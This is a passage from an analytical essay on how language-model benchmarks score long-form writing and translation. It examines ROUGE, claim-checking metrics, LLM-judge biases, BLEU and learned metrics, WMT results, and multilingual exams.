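| Pegasus, trained to summarize | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| XSUM's own reference summaries | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

The reference summaries were the worst in the table on all three criteria. They are the bold opening sentences of the BBC articles, not summaries written for this purpose, and they can contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. ROUGE gives a summary a higher score the more it resembles them. In HELM, OPT had a higher ROUGE-2 score on XSUM than text-davinci-002, but readers rated text-davinci-002 higher on all three criteria, though only barely on coherence.

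The bad references also affected the summaries that models wrote. For XSUM, HELM used reference summaries as the examples in its prompts. When Zhang and colleagues did the same, the faithfulness of text-davinci-002 fell from 0.97 to 0.77, presumably because the model imitated the unsupported details along with the style. HELM's prompts therefore kept it from measuring how faithful the best summarizer could be.

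To see how well ROUGE-L tracked the ratings, Zhang and colleagues compared the two rankings of 18 combinations of model and prompt. The correlation runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

| Human rating | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.54 | −0.27 |
| Coherence | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.30 |

ROUGE-L did best on the qualities for which the references had good ratings. Better references would therefore help, but even with a perfect reference, a text could still score well with a "not" missing or added.

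The positive correlations on CNN/DailyMail seem to conflict with HELM's "anti-correlated" result. The wide range in system quality may partly explain the discrepancy. Without examples, two of the smaller GPT-3 models had relevance ratings below 2, while the best model had 4.6, and almost any metric can detect such a gap. ROUGE-L did worse among good systems, where it scored the specially trained summarizers above language models that readers liked at least as much.

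### Summaries of whole novels

ROUGE remained in use long after these results. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) used ROUGE-L to score summaries of English novels. All 11 models scored between 0.110 and 0.176. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored highest, although it ranked eighth overall.

The overall score is the mean of the five tests. Dividing the gap between the best and worst model on a test by five gives the most that the test can contribute to the difference between any two models:

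| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need facts from several passages | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Questions that need one passage | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.064 |
| Multiple-choice questions about novels | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.050 |
| Repeating a passage from a long conversation | 0.099 | 0.256 | 0.031 |
| Summaries of novels | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.013 |

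The writing test counts for a fifth of the score, but removing it would leave all 11 models in the same order. The ranking contains almost no information about how well the models summarize books, though a reader might reasonably assume that the top models were the best at it.

It is also unclear whether the ROUGE-L scores show which models wrote better summaries. Zhang and colleagues found that when language models' scores on news articles differed by more than 0.05, readers usually saw a difference too. Nobody has shown that this holds for novels, but if it did, it would separate only the two lowest-scoring models from a few of the highest-scoring ones.

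The printed example suggests why the scores are so low and so close together. The reference summary of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* begins with the book's stream-of-consciousness form, so a model that begins with the plot loses points. The software that disguises names also appears to have changed the title of the book's last part from "The Lighthouse" to "The Kindergarten" in the reference, though the characters still sail to a lighthouse.

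Mai and Attia acknowledge that better tests were available and mention *HELMET* (2025), a long-document suite from Princeton and Intel with seven kinds of task. It uses language models as graders because their scores are more reliable. Because HELM is in maintenance mode, this leaderboard will keep its ROUGE scores.

### Checking one claim at a time

A more recent approach splits a long text into claims short enough to check. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced an influential version in *FActScore* (2023), which they tested on biographies:

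1. A language model divides each sentence into single facts, such as "she was born in Lyon" and "she was a chemist".
2. A search program finds relevant passages in Wikipedia.
3. A model decides whether the passages support each fact.
4. The score is the share of facts with support.

FActScore breaks model-written biographies into short factual claims and measures the percentage that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored only 58% in 2023. An automatic version of the metric came within two percentage points of the scores from human checkers, but biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are easy to check.

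*Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the idea to other topics with a system called SAFE. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops irrelevant ones, and checks the rest with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76, so treating the crowdworkers' labels as correct would have underrated SAFE.

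A model can raise its share of supported claims by writing very little. SAFE's scoring formula therefore also rewards the number of supported facts, up to a target *K* that stands for how much a reader wants:

F1@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of claims with support. *R* is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, with a maximum of 1. The choice of *K* can decide which of two answers wins:

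| Answer | Supported claims | *P* | Score if *K* = 16 | Score if *K* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Long | 54 of 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

A reader who wants a quick overview is better off with the short answer, which has one error, while a reader who needs detail may accept six errors to get 35 more facts. A suite that publishes results for only one value of *K* applies the same preference to all readers.

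Claim checking works because it turns one long grading problem into many short ones, but this also limits it. Shuffling the sentences of a good essay would barely change its score, because nearly all the claims would still have support.

### Rubrics and the judges who apply them

A rubric can cover more than facts. It lists the criteria a good answer should meet, often with a weight for each, and a person or an LLM judge decides which ones the text satisfies. Suppose a rubric for an article about a vaccine gives five points for reporting the trial's result correctly, three for explaining the main side effect and two for naming the trial's funder. An article that leaves out the side effect but meets the other two criteria earns seven points out of ten.

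The experts who write a rubric supply the knowledge needed for grading, which in principle makes the judge's job easier. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task and also shows the judge examples graded by human experts. It describes exact match and ROUGE as increasingly obsolete for complex writing, and criticizes many earlier rubrics as too coarse. But writing a detailed rubric for every task is a lot of work for experts, and an answer can get no credit for a good point that nobody anticipated.

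*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether clearer criteria make LLM judges agree more with people. Five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored news summaries and answers in medical conversations under six conditions, among them the original guidelines, published judging methods and rewritten rubrics. Clarifying the rubrics without using human ratings made the judges agree more with one another, but not with people.

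*HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, found that its LLM judges' scores correlated above 0.5 with one another. DeepSeek-V3's scores were closest to the human experts' scores, but the GLM and GPT judges correlated very poorly with the experts. Agreement among judges may therefore reflect a shared bias. Using three judges, as HELM Capabilities did on two of its tests, reduces random errors but can't remove a preference that all three share.

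### Comparing two answers

Many evaluators ask a judge which of two answers is better, rather than giving each an absolute score, and then compute how often each model wins. Comparing is often easier than grading because the judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what deserves a seven out of ten, but comparisons have their own biases.

Language models used as judges can favour longer answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested for this bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. Two early judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

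Stronger judges still favored longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to be more concise or more verbose. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose. They used a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. This correction can go too far for long-form writing, where a longer report is sometimes better because it contains more.

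Judges may also favour text like their own. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about ten percentage points higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. They had too little data to be sure of the cause. A model might prefer its own style, or it might have learned to value the same qualities it has learned to produce. Either way, a developer whose model serves as the judge may gain an advantage.

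A simpler bias concerns which answer comes first. Chen and colleagues showed judges the same pairs of creative texts in both orders and recorded how often the choice followed the position instead of the text. The last column below estimates how often each judge agreed with the human experts on the remaining pairs, assuming that there were no ties:

| Judge | Choice followed position | Overall agreement with experts | Agreement on remaining pairs |
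|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% | 56% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 51% | 55% |

Showing a judge each pair of texts in both orders and averaging the results keeps either text from benefiting from its position. But a judge that always picks the first text then scores 50%, so its verdicts are worthless. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Kimi almost always chose the same text in both orders but agreed with the experts only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek was consistent on only 38% of the pairs, but those verdicts were much more useful. An evaluator could keep DeepSeek's consistent verdicts and have people judge the remaining pairs.

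### Judges and experts on long texts

Most tests of LLM judges use short answers, typically averaging under 500 tokens. Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test these judges on English and Chinese texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. It has 1,944 items from six datasets, including research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews, all with judgments from human experts. Seven models served as judges, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Depending on the run, they received a rubric, a reference such as an expert's report, both, or neither.

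For most items, the benchmark measures how often a judge prefers the same one of two texts as the experts. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, agreed with them 67% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations was 56%. The results varied widely by type of text, as these averages over the eight judge set-ups show:

| What the judge assesses | No guidance, % | Rubric, % | Reference, % |
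|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports as plain text | 55 | 71 | 63 |
| Research reports with their original layout | 42 | 48 | 42 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 55 | 62 | 61 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58 | 49 | 54 |
| Creative writing | 58 | 58 | – |
| Insight in medical reviews | 52 | 48 | 50 |
| Whether a final answer is correct | 55 | 55 | 82 |

Most of the apparently large overall gain from references comes from the last row, where the judge only has to compare a final answer with the correct one. On the five other measures with references, agreement rose by about two percentage points on average. Rubrics were more useful for research reports and for structure, but they made judgments of the surveys' content worse.

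Chen and colleagues are a little harsh in describing the 56% average as only slightly better than the 50% that guessing would achieve. When judges score texts one at a time, they may give two texts the same score, and a tie counts as a mistake unless the experts also called it a tie. The benchmark also counts a mistake when a judge runs out of room for the text or refuses to grade it on safety grounds. A figure below 50% therefore doesn't mean a judge preferred the worse text most of the time.

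The panel also had no judges from Anthropic or Google, and newer models may do better. But general ability predicted performance poorly here. GPT-5.2 averaged only 46% without guidance, below the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-32B did worse on average with step-by-step reasoning turned on. An evaluator should test a new judge on the kind of text it will grade rather than rely on its general leaderboard rank.

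### Creative writing

Creative writing has no facts to check, and a detailed rubric may penalize the originality it is supposed to reward. Researchers have responded with many separate tests. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) searched 3,101 papers and found 497 benchmarks of creativity, most of which their creators had run in isolation. They converted 78 datasets into a common format modelled on HELM and tested 83 models on the 67 datasets that mainly use text. Of those 67, 20 cover stories and other narratives. The rest cover brainstorming, problem solving, science, figurative language and humour, so much of the suite involves short answers.

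Each dataset keeps its original metric, and 24 of them use LLM judges. Judges can differ in strictness, so a model might gain points by having a lenient one. Beaty and colleagues corrected for this with a relative of the item response theory that Epoch AI uses:

1. Two of three judges, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, score each set of answers.
2. A statistical model estimates how strict each judge is and how sharply it distinguishes good answers from bad ones.
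3. It then estimates the quality of the answers that best explains both judges' scores.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was much more lenient than the other two judges. Correcting for differences in strictness changed the models' order very little, with a correlation of 0.95 between the rankings before and after. But the method can't correct for a preference that all three judges share. If they all overrate ornate prose, for example, it will still score too high after the correction.

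Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 led the ranking, and all three now have successors. Scores in the six areas rose and fell together, and a single factor explained 81.5% of the variation between models. CreativityPrism, an earlier and smaller suite with 17 models and nine tasks, had found weaker links between areas. The higher figure may be partly due to the wide range of models, as in other studies of this kind. The factor correlated at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro scores, so a general knowledge test partly indicates how creative a model is but can't replace a creativity test.

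Asking 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised their scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the change between conditions, while turning on reasoning in ten other models raised theirs by only 0.34. A suite that gives every model the same plain prompt may underestimate what models can write for a user who asks for originality.

Beaty and colleagues also compared models with people on five tasks, including writing a short story. After removing invalid entries, they had 201 people and 80 model evaluations, and the best person still beat the best model. They measured novelty and diversity with software that compares the meanings of texts, and adjusted the scores for length. This avoids relying on a judge's taste, but a strange story can score well without being good, and the scores don't show which stories readers would enjoy.

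### Facts, coherence and style

Evaluators have made the most progress with factual support. They can check most of the claims in a long report at a reasonable cost if reliable sources exist. But a text can be accurate without helping the reader. In one case from Chen and colleagues, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but addressed the orientation problem in only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A claim checker could have given it a score just as high, since true background information would pass the check even if it didn't help the user.

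Coherence over many pages is harder to measure. Rubrics improved the judges' assessment of how surveys were organized, but only to 62% agreement with experts. When four of the stronger judges worked without guidance, their agreement generally fell as surveys and fully formatted reports got longer. It didn't fall for stories or medical reviews, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Claim checkers can also miss contradictions within a text, especially in fiction. If a character's eyes change from blue to brown between chapters, no outside source can reveal the mistake. A useful test would plant such contradictions at known distances and count how many a judge finds.

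Style is hard to score because readers disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to produce high-quality news summaries and asked people to compare them with summaries from text-davinci-002. Overall, the two did about equally well, but individual readers consistently preferred one or the other. In *HoWToBench*, even experts' scores correlated at only 0.67 with one another. A better judge can't remove these differences in taste, and a single style score averages over them. A publisher choosing a model would learn more from having its own readers compare the outputs than from such a score.

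## Translation and languages other than English

HELM's designers left out translation in 2022 because they were testing models built for English text. In December 2023, Liang and colleagues included the WMT14 translation test in HELM Lite. HELM Capabilities, released in March 2025, again has no translation test.

WMT14 comes from the 2014 edition of WMT, a yearly contest for translation systems. The model translates single sentences into English from Czech, French, German, Hindi or Russian, so it never has to write in another language. Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, got the best score, although GPT-4 led the suite as a whole. Liang and colleagues told readers to take the translation result "with a grain of salt" because it was based on BLEU. The test's age was another reason for doubt, since its sentences and reference translations had been public for nine years, long enough to end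 up in training data.

The best-known index of late 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, doesn't include translation among its nine tests in version 5 either. Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily an English-language suite. The company also runs a multilingual exam, Global-MMLU-Lite, but reports the results separately, so they don't affect a model's place in the index.

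### What BLEU counts

BLEU measures how many of a translation's words and phrases also appear in a reference translation:

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of the translation's single words that appear in the reference, *p*₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. The factor *b* penalizes short translations, which could otherwise score well by including only the words most likely to match. It is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the number of words in the reference and *c* the number in the translation.

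Suppose the reference is "The patient should take two tablets every morning before breakfast". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, three translations would score as follows:

| Translation | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | *b* | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient should take ten tablets every morning before breakfast | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.66 |
| The patient should take two tablets | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
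| Each morning, the patient should take two pills before eating breakfast | 8/11 | 4/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 1 | 0.39 |

The only acceptable translation ranks last, and the one that could poison the patient ranks first. Evaluators usually pool the counts over a whole test, which evens out some of these chance errors. But pooling doesn't help if the better system also paraphrases more, because it then loses points throughout the test.

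A related metric, chrF, counts shared strings of characters instead of words. It gives partial credit when a translation has the right word with the wrong ending, which matters in languages such as Czech or Finnish, where a noun has many forms.

### Metrics that learn from human ratings

COMET is a multilingual language model further trained on translations that people had rated. It takes the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. Google's MetricX works on the same principle. CometKiwi, a version of COMET, compares the translation only with the source, so it can score translations of text that nobody has translated by hand.

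A learned metric can give similar scores to translations that use "pills" and "tablets" when the two words mean the same thing. But the score comes with no explanation, and the metric was trained on older systems' mistakes, which may differ from those of today's models.

Human evaluators at WMT mark individual errors in translations. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a professional translator highlights each faulty word or phrase, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates it minor or major. A formula then adds up the penalties. If a minor error costs one point and a major one costs five, the translation with ten tablets scores −5 and the one with pills scores 0, the reverse of their BLEU ranking. ESA (Error Span Annotation) is a quicker method in which the annotator marks errors as minor or major without categorizing them, then scores the whole passage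 from 0 to 100.

### The 2025 contest

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems on 30 language pairs. Research teams and companies submitted 36 of the systems, and the organizers added the other 24, which were language models and online translation services. Most of the test texts dated from early 2025, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The organizers also kept the news articles, social media posts and speech clips that software predicted would be hardest to translate.

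People then judged around 18 systems in each of 16 language pairs, using MQM for two pairs and ESA for the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, reached the top group in 14 of them. But the scores of the leading general models varied a good deal with the language:

| Language pair | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 86.9 |
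| English to Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 |

Claude 4 would have been a poor choice for an Icelandic publisher, despite its general reputation and its performance in Chinese. Model size did not reliably predict quality either, since Algharb, built on a model with 14 billion parameters, had the highest score of all on English to Chinese.

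Professional human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. This is limited evidence against human translators. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the agencies' translations were not checked as a published novel or a sworn legal translation would be, and that annotators may have had their own preferences in style and wording.

A second review of 40 of the Serbian documents also shows what error marking can miss. A translation researcher highlighted unusually natural, idiomatic passages as well as mistakes. GemTrans had the most such passages, covering 5.7% of its words, compared with about 4% for the human translation. It had ranked only eighth or ninth officially, partly because it also made many grammatical errors. ESA deducts points for errors but has no separate way to credit good passages. The researcher also found that the official annotators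 had left some nonexistent words unmarked and had flagged some correct passages.

On passages that every annotator scored, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.23 for English to Chinese. The translations themselves probably explain part of this difference. The Arabic systems scored anywhere from 1 to 77, so it was easy to tell good from bad, while the Chinese systems all scored between 70 and 89. Small differences in the Chinese ranking therefore deserve little weight.

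### Systems tuned to the metric

The organizers couldn't afford to have people judge all 60 systems, so they used an automatic ranking to decide which ones to include. For most languages it combined five scores: MetricX, two members of the COMET family, and two LLM judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first in that ranking for every language pair that people judged except English to Bhojpuri. The human judges placed it lower. In this table, the places count the human translation as one of the entrants:

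| Language pair | Best system's human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score | Its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 88.2 | 2–4 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 87.1 | 2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 70.3 | 5–6 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 3.2 | 11–16 |

This is probably because its developers had trained it to score well on a larger version of one of those COMET metrics and on an LLM judge that used the same prompting method. Other systems with a similar design also dropped when people judged them. Many teams also used metrics after training, and eleven reported having their system generate many candidate translations and keep the one a metric rated closest to the rest. Three months earlier, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that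 the automatic ranking might favour systems that choose their output this way.

This is another example of Goodhart's law. The evidence is clearer than it was for the HotpotQA leaderboard because the optimization is documented and people judged the same translations. Training on the metric doesn't seem to have ruined the system, which was still the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs and beat Gemini on Chinese. But its metric scores overstated its quality slightly in some languages and enormously in one.

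Metrics also disagree. For each passage, Kocmi and colleagues used each metric to sort the systems' translations into ten groups from worst to best. In 24% of cases, two metrics put the same translation at least six groups apart. Averaging over many passages hides most of this disagreement, so a metric can rank systems reasonably well and still be useless for deciding whether one translation is safe to send.

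### Language models as translation judges

WMT also runs a contest for translation metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while older reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual passages. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, presents the result as more one-sided. It cites the 2025 contest as evidence that metrics like xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well and that leading language models are better judges.

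The 2026 results fit that description much better. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent on its own translation models, reproduces them for eight language pairs. The first column of numbers measures how well a metric's score differences between translations track the human ones, and the second how well it ranks whole systems. Both have a maximum of 1:

| Evaluator | Kind | Single passages | Whole systems |
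|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | Trained on ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU (a form of BLEU) | Shared word pieces | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET XXL | Trained on ratings | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly, using Llama 3.3 70B | LLM judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |

In *Hy-MT3*, LLM judges beat the conventional metrics only when they were based on recent, capable models. The judge based on the older Llama model did worse than chrF, COMET22 and spBLEU, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the LLM judges clearly beat conventional metrics.

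More surprisingly, chrF and BLEU ranked systems better than the COMET metrics did. The references may have helped them. According to WMT (2026), any references in the 2026 test would be machine translations corrected by people or selected by software. A good machine translation is likely to share more wording with such a reference than with one written from scratch by a person. It would therefore be risky to bring BLEU back into a suite because of these results, especially if the suite uses other kinds of references.

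LLM judges may also favor some ways of translating over others. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that ranks corrected machine translations above translations people wrote from scratch. The corrected translations may be more polished. Alternatively, because the judge has no reference translation, it may score text that stays close to the source's structure above freer translations.

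Tencent's own comparison of models suggests another bias. It uses TransRubric, a method in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model look for errors and score each translation. For comparison, Tencent also scored the translations with GEMBA, a simpler method, using an open model from OpenAI as the judge. These are the averages for four leading models with reasoning turned on:

| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
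|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |

The order of the four models is exactly reversed, with DeepSeek's model first when it is one of the judges and last when it isn't. The GEMBA scores are too close for their order to mean much, but a two-point lead for a model that helps score its own output is a reason for caution.

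TransRubric also scores more consistently than human annotators, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy. When ten annotators with degrees in English scored the same translations, the standard deviation of their scores for a translation was typically about 16 points. Across ten runs of TransRubric, it was about three. Yet when picking the better of two translations, TransRubric agreed with the experts only 60% of the time. That was still better than seven of the ten annotators, which suggests that strong translations have become hard to tell apart.

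Developers can tune systems to LLM judges as easily as to COMET. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a series of candidate translations, and LLM judges compare them in pairs and vote for a winner. This method may well produce better translations, but any leaderboard that relies on a similar judge will overrate it, which is why WMT still bases the contest on human evaluation.

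### Dialects and low-resource languages

The Egyptian Arabic results show the largest gap between human and automatic scores. Human annotators gave each of the four systems with the best automatic scores less than 4 points out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues explain that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required. A metric that only compares a translation's meaning with the source cannot detect that the translation is in the wrong variety.

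A score of 3 mostly reflects a failure to do what the task required, and an Egyptian reader may still understand the text. Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, had a similar problem. Llama 3.1 8B was supposed to write Cyrillic but used Latin letters for 99.7% of its words. Some annotators marked every word in such texts as an error, and their scores for this same fault ranged from 10 to 90. A user who can convert the script automatically would care much less about it than those scores imply.

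Evaluation becomes unreliable for low-resource languages, which have little text for training. In Maasai, spoken in Kenya, the best system scored 9.8 points and the professional human translation 9.6. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. But the human translation scored about as low as the best system, and annotators' scores had a correlation of only 0.17. The reference or the annotation may therefore be partly at fault, and the test can't show how far the systems are from good Maasai.

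The organizers didn't trust learned metrics for Maasai or for Bhojpuri, an Indian language, so they used only a version of chrF for both. chrF ranked Gemini first in Bhojpuri, as the human judges did, but in Maasai it ranked Gemini well behind several systems that the judges thought worse.

Newer models appear to do much better, at least by LLM judges. These are TransRubric scores from *Hy-MT3* for three models with reasoning turned on:

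| Model | English and 31 major languages | English and 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin and five other languages of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95 | 90 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 89 | 70 | 33 |

The last column covers Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese. A buyer who looked only at major languages would see little reason to pay for the largest model, and would then be surprised by how poorly a smaller one handled Uyghur.

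The high scores in the last column are also the least certain. For major languages, GEMBA's score for GPT-6.1 Sol is only three points below TransRubric's. For the languages of China, it is 20 points below, at 72. If the two methods only used the scale differently, the gap should be about the same everywhere, so it seems more likely that at least one of the judges is too weak in these languages to grade the translations.

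Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced three much smaller languages for the 2026 contest: Ladin and Ligurian, both spoken in northern Italy, and Northern Sámi. *Hy-MT3* leaves out all three when it reports results on that year's test, so its average covers only the other 20 language pairs and does not measure translation quality for the languages where it is probably lowest.

### Whole documents

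HELM Lite's translation test used single sentences, so it missed problems that arise only in longer texts. For example, the English "you" can be the formal *Sie* or the informal *du* in German. Either may be right in a given sentence, but the translation is wrong if two characters switch between them from one page to the next.

WMT now supplies whole documents, or long sections of them. In 2025 the organizers asked each language model to translate a document in one go and keep its paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 managed this for 97% of the material, Claude 4 for 68% and Llama 3.1 8B for 27%. Where a model failed, the organizers split the text and had the model translate the paragraphs one by one, so the published scores don't fully reflect the failure.

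Scoring has changed more slowly than the test texts. All the automatic metrics graded one paragraph at a time, so they couldn't detect a switch from formal *Sie* to informal *du* between paragraphs. Annotators using ESA saw several paragraphs together but still scored each passage separately. For MQM, the organizers cut documents to at most 12 sentences to keep annotators from tiring.

Fiction got the highest scores in most languages, even though voice and style matter most there. The organizers had only enough stories for two documents per source language, so they couldn't select the hardest ones the way they did for news. They also suggest that annotators looking for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice. Speech was the hardest, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. In Estonian, the best system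 scored 97 on fiction and 71 on speech.

### What a general suite could borrow

For widely spoken languages, researchers have better ways to measure translation than the ones general suites use. HELM Lite used a nine-year-old test scored with BLEU, although learned metrics already existed. Later suites dropped translation instead of updating how they tested it.

Cost doesn't fully explain this. The organizers paid $31.70 for GPT-4.1's translations of the main 2025 test in all its languages, and $250.80 for Gemini's, because Gemini reasoned before answering. Both sums are far smaller than what HELM's first release spent on commercial models. Human judgment is the expensive part. The reported time per passage implies that annotators spent roughly 2,100 hours on 14 of the language pairs, which no general suite could repeat for every new model.

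A suite could instead use WMT's newest texts with a recent LLM judge, and check that judge each year against WMT's human scores. The judge should come from a developer whose models aren't in the comparison, or the suite should at least publish results from two judges. The judge may not need to be expensive. Machine Translate's *WMT26* reproduces the programme of the October 2026 conference, in which the evaluation findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". An open judge would also stay available from year to year.

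The texts would also need replacing regularly. *North Small Translate* describes WMT24++, a test from two years earlier, as mostly "solved" by the best systems, and the 2026 test as much harder.

This arrangement would work for Czech or Japanese. Neither the metrics nor the human scores are dependable for Maasai, so a suite's developers would first have to help create a dependable way to measure translation quality.

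### Exams in other languages

Suites that cover languages other than English mostly use multiple-choice exams, in Arabic or Swahili for example. These are useful tests of comprehension and knowledge, but a model can get full marks without writing a sentence in the language. Such an exam would not have revealed that models wrote Modern Standard Arabic for Egyptians, or used Latin letters for a reader who wanted Cyrillic.

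Many of these exams are also translations of English ones, and translation can change how hard a question is. For example, the Chinese word for homeostasis is *wěntài*, literally "stable state", which nearly gives away the answer to MMLU's question about the body's ability to maintain its normal state. Other questions are just as hard in translation but no longer relevant. Even a perfect Arabic translation of MMLU's questions on US foreign policy would still test knowledge of the United States.

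Machine translation lets test suites cover far more languages. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) used it with datasets for four tasks and 198 languages, and found that the results were reliable in some cases and misleading in others. The method is most tempting for languages that have no tests of their own, but machine translation is often worst for those languages. A low score may then mean that the model handles the language poorly, or that the translated question no longer makes sense.

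HELM Arabic, which Stanford CRFM launched in December 2025 with the company Arabic.AI, relies less on translation. Only one of its seven tests is a translated version of an English exam:

| Test | Content |
|---|---|
| AlGhafa | Multiple-choice questions drawn from existing public datasets |
| ArabicMMLU | School exams from North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf |
| Arabic EXAMS | High school exams |
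| MadinahQA | Arabic language and grammar |
| AraTrust | Safety questions that people wrote for the Arab region |
| ALRAGE | Open-ended questions about a passage, graded by a model |
| ArbMMLU-HT | MMLU in a human translation |

The designers labelled multiple-choice options with Arabic letters, as an Arabic exam would, and gave the models no solved examples. They turned reasoning off wherever they could and excluded models that always reason. This made conditions more equal, but because of the exclusions, a buyer can't assume the top-ranked model is the best available for Arabic.

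LLM-X, a model from leaderboard partner Arabic.AI, came first overall and on six of the seven tests. Arabic.AI's involvement is a reason for suspicion, but anyone can check the published prompts and answers. LLM-X led on the translated MMLU but not on ArabicMMLU, the exam written in Arabic for Arab schools. This might be a sign that translated and local exams measure different things, but the evidence is weak because ArabicMMLU was one of the two tests affected by the bug that left out passages.

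Qwen3 235B was the best open-weight model, with a mean score of 0.786, and three other multilingual open-weight models made the top ten. Open models built for Arabic did worse, but the newest dated from October 2024, so their age may explain the lower scores better than their specialization.

HELM Arabic includes local questions, but it has no translation and only one test that Stanford CRFM describes as open-ended. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* covers 30 languages and a broader mix of tasks: translation, open-ended writing, summaries of texts in another language, puzzles about how languages work, and grading other models' answers. Results varied widely across tasks and languages, and human ratings revealed limits in the automatic scores. A model's exam result in a language is therefore weak evidence of how well it writes in that language.

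## Conversation, long tasks and professional work

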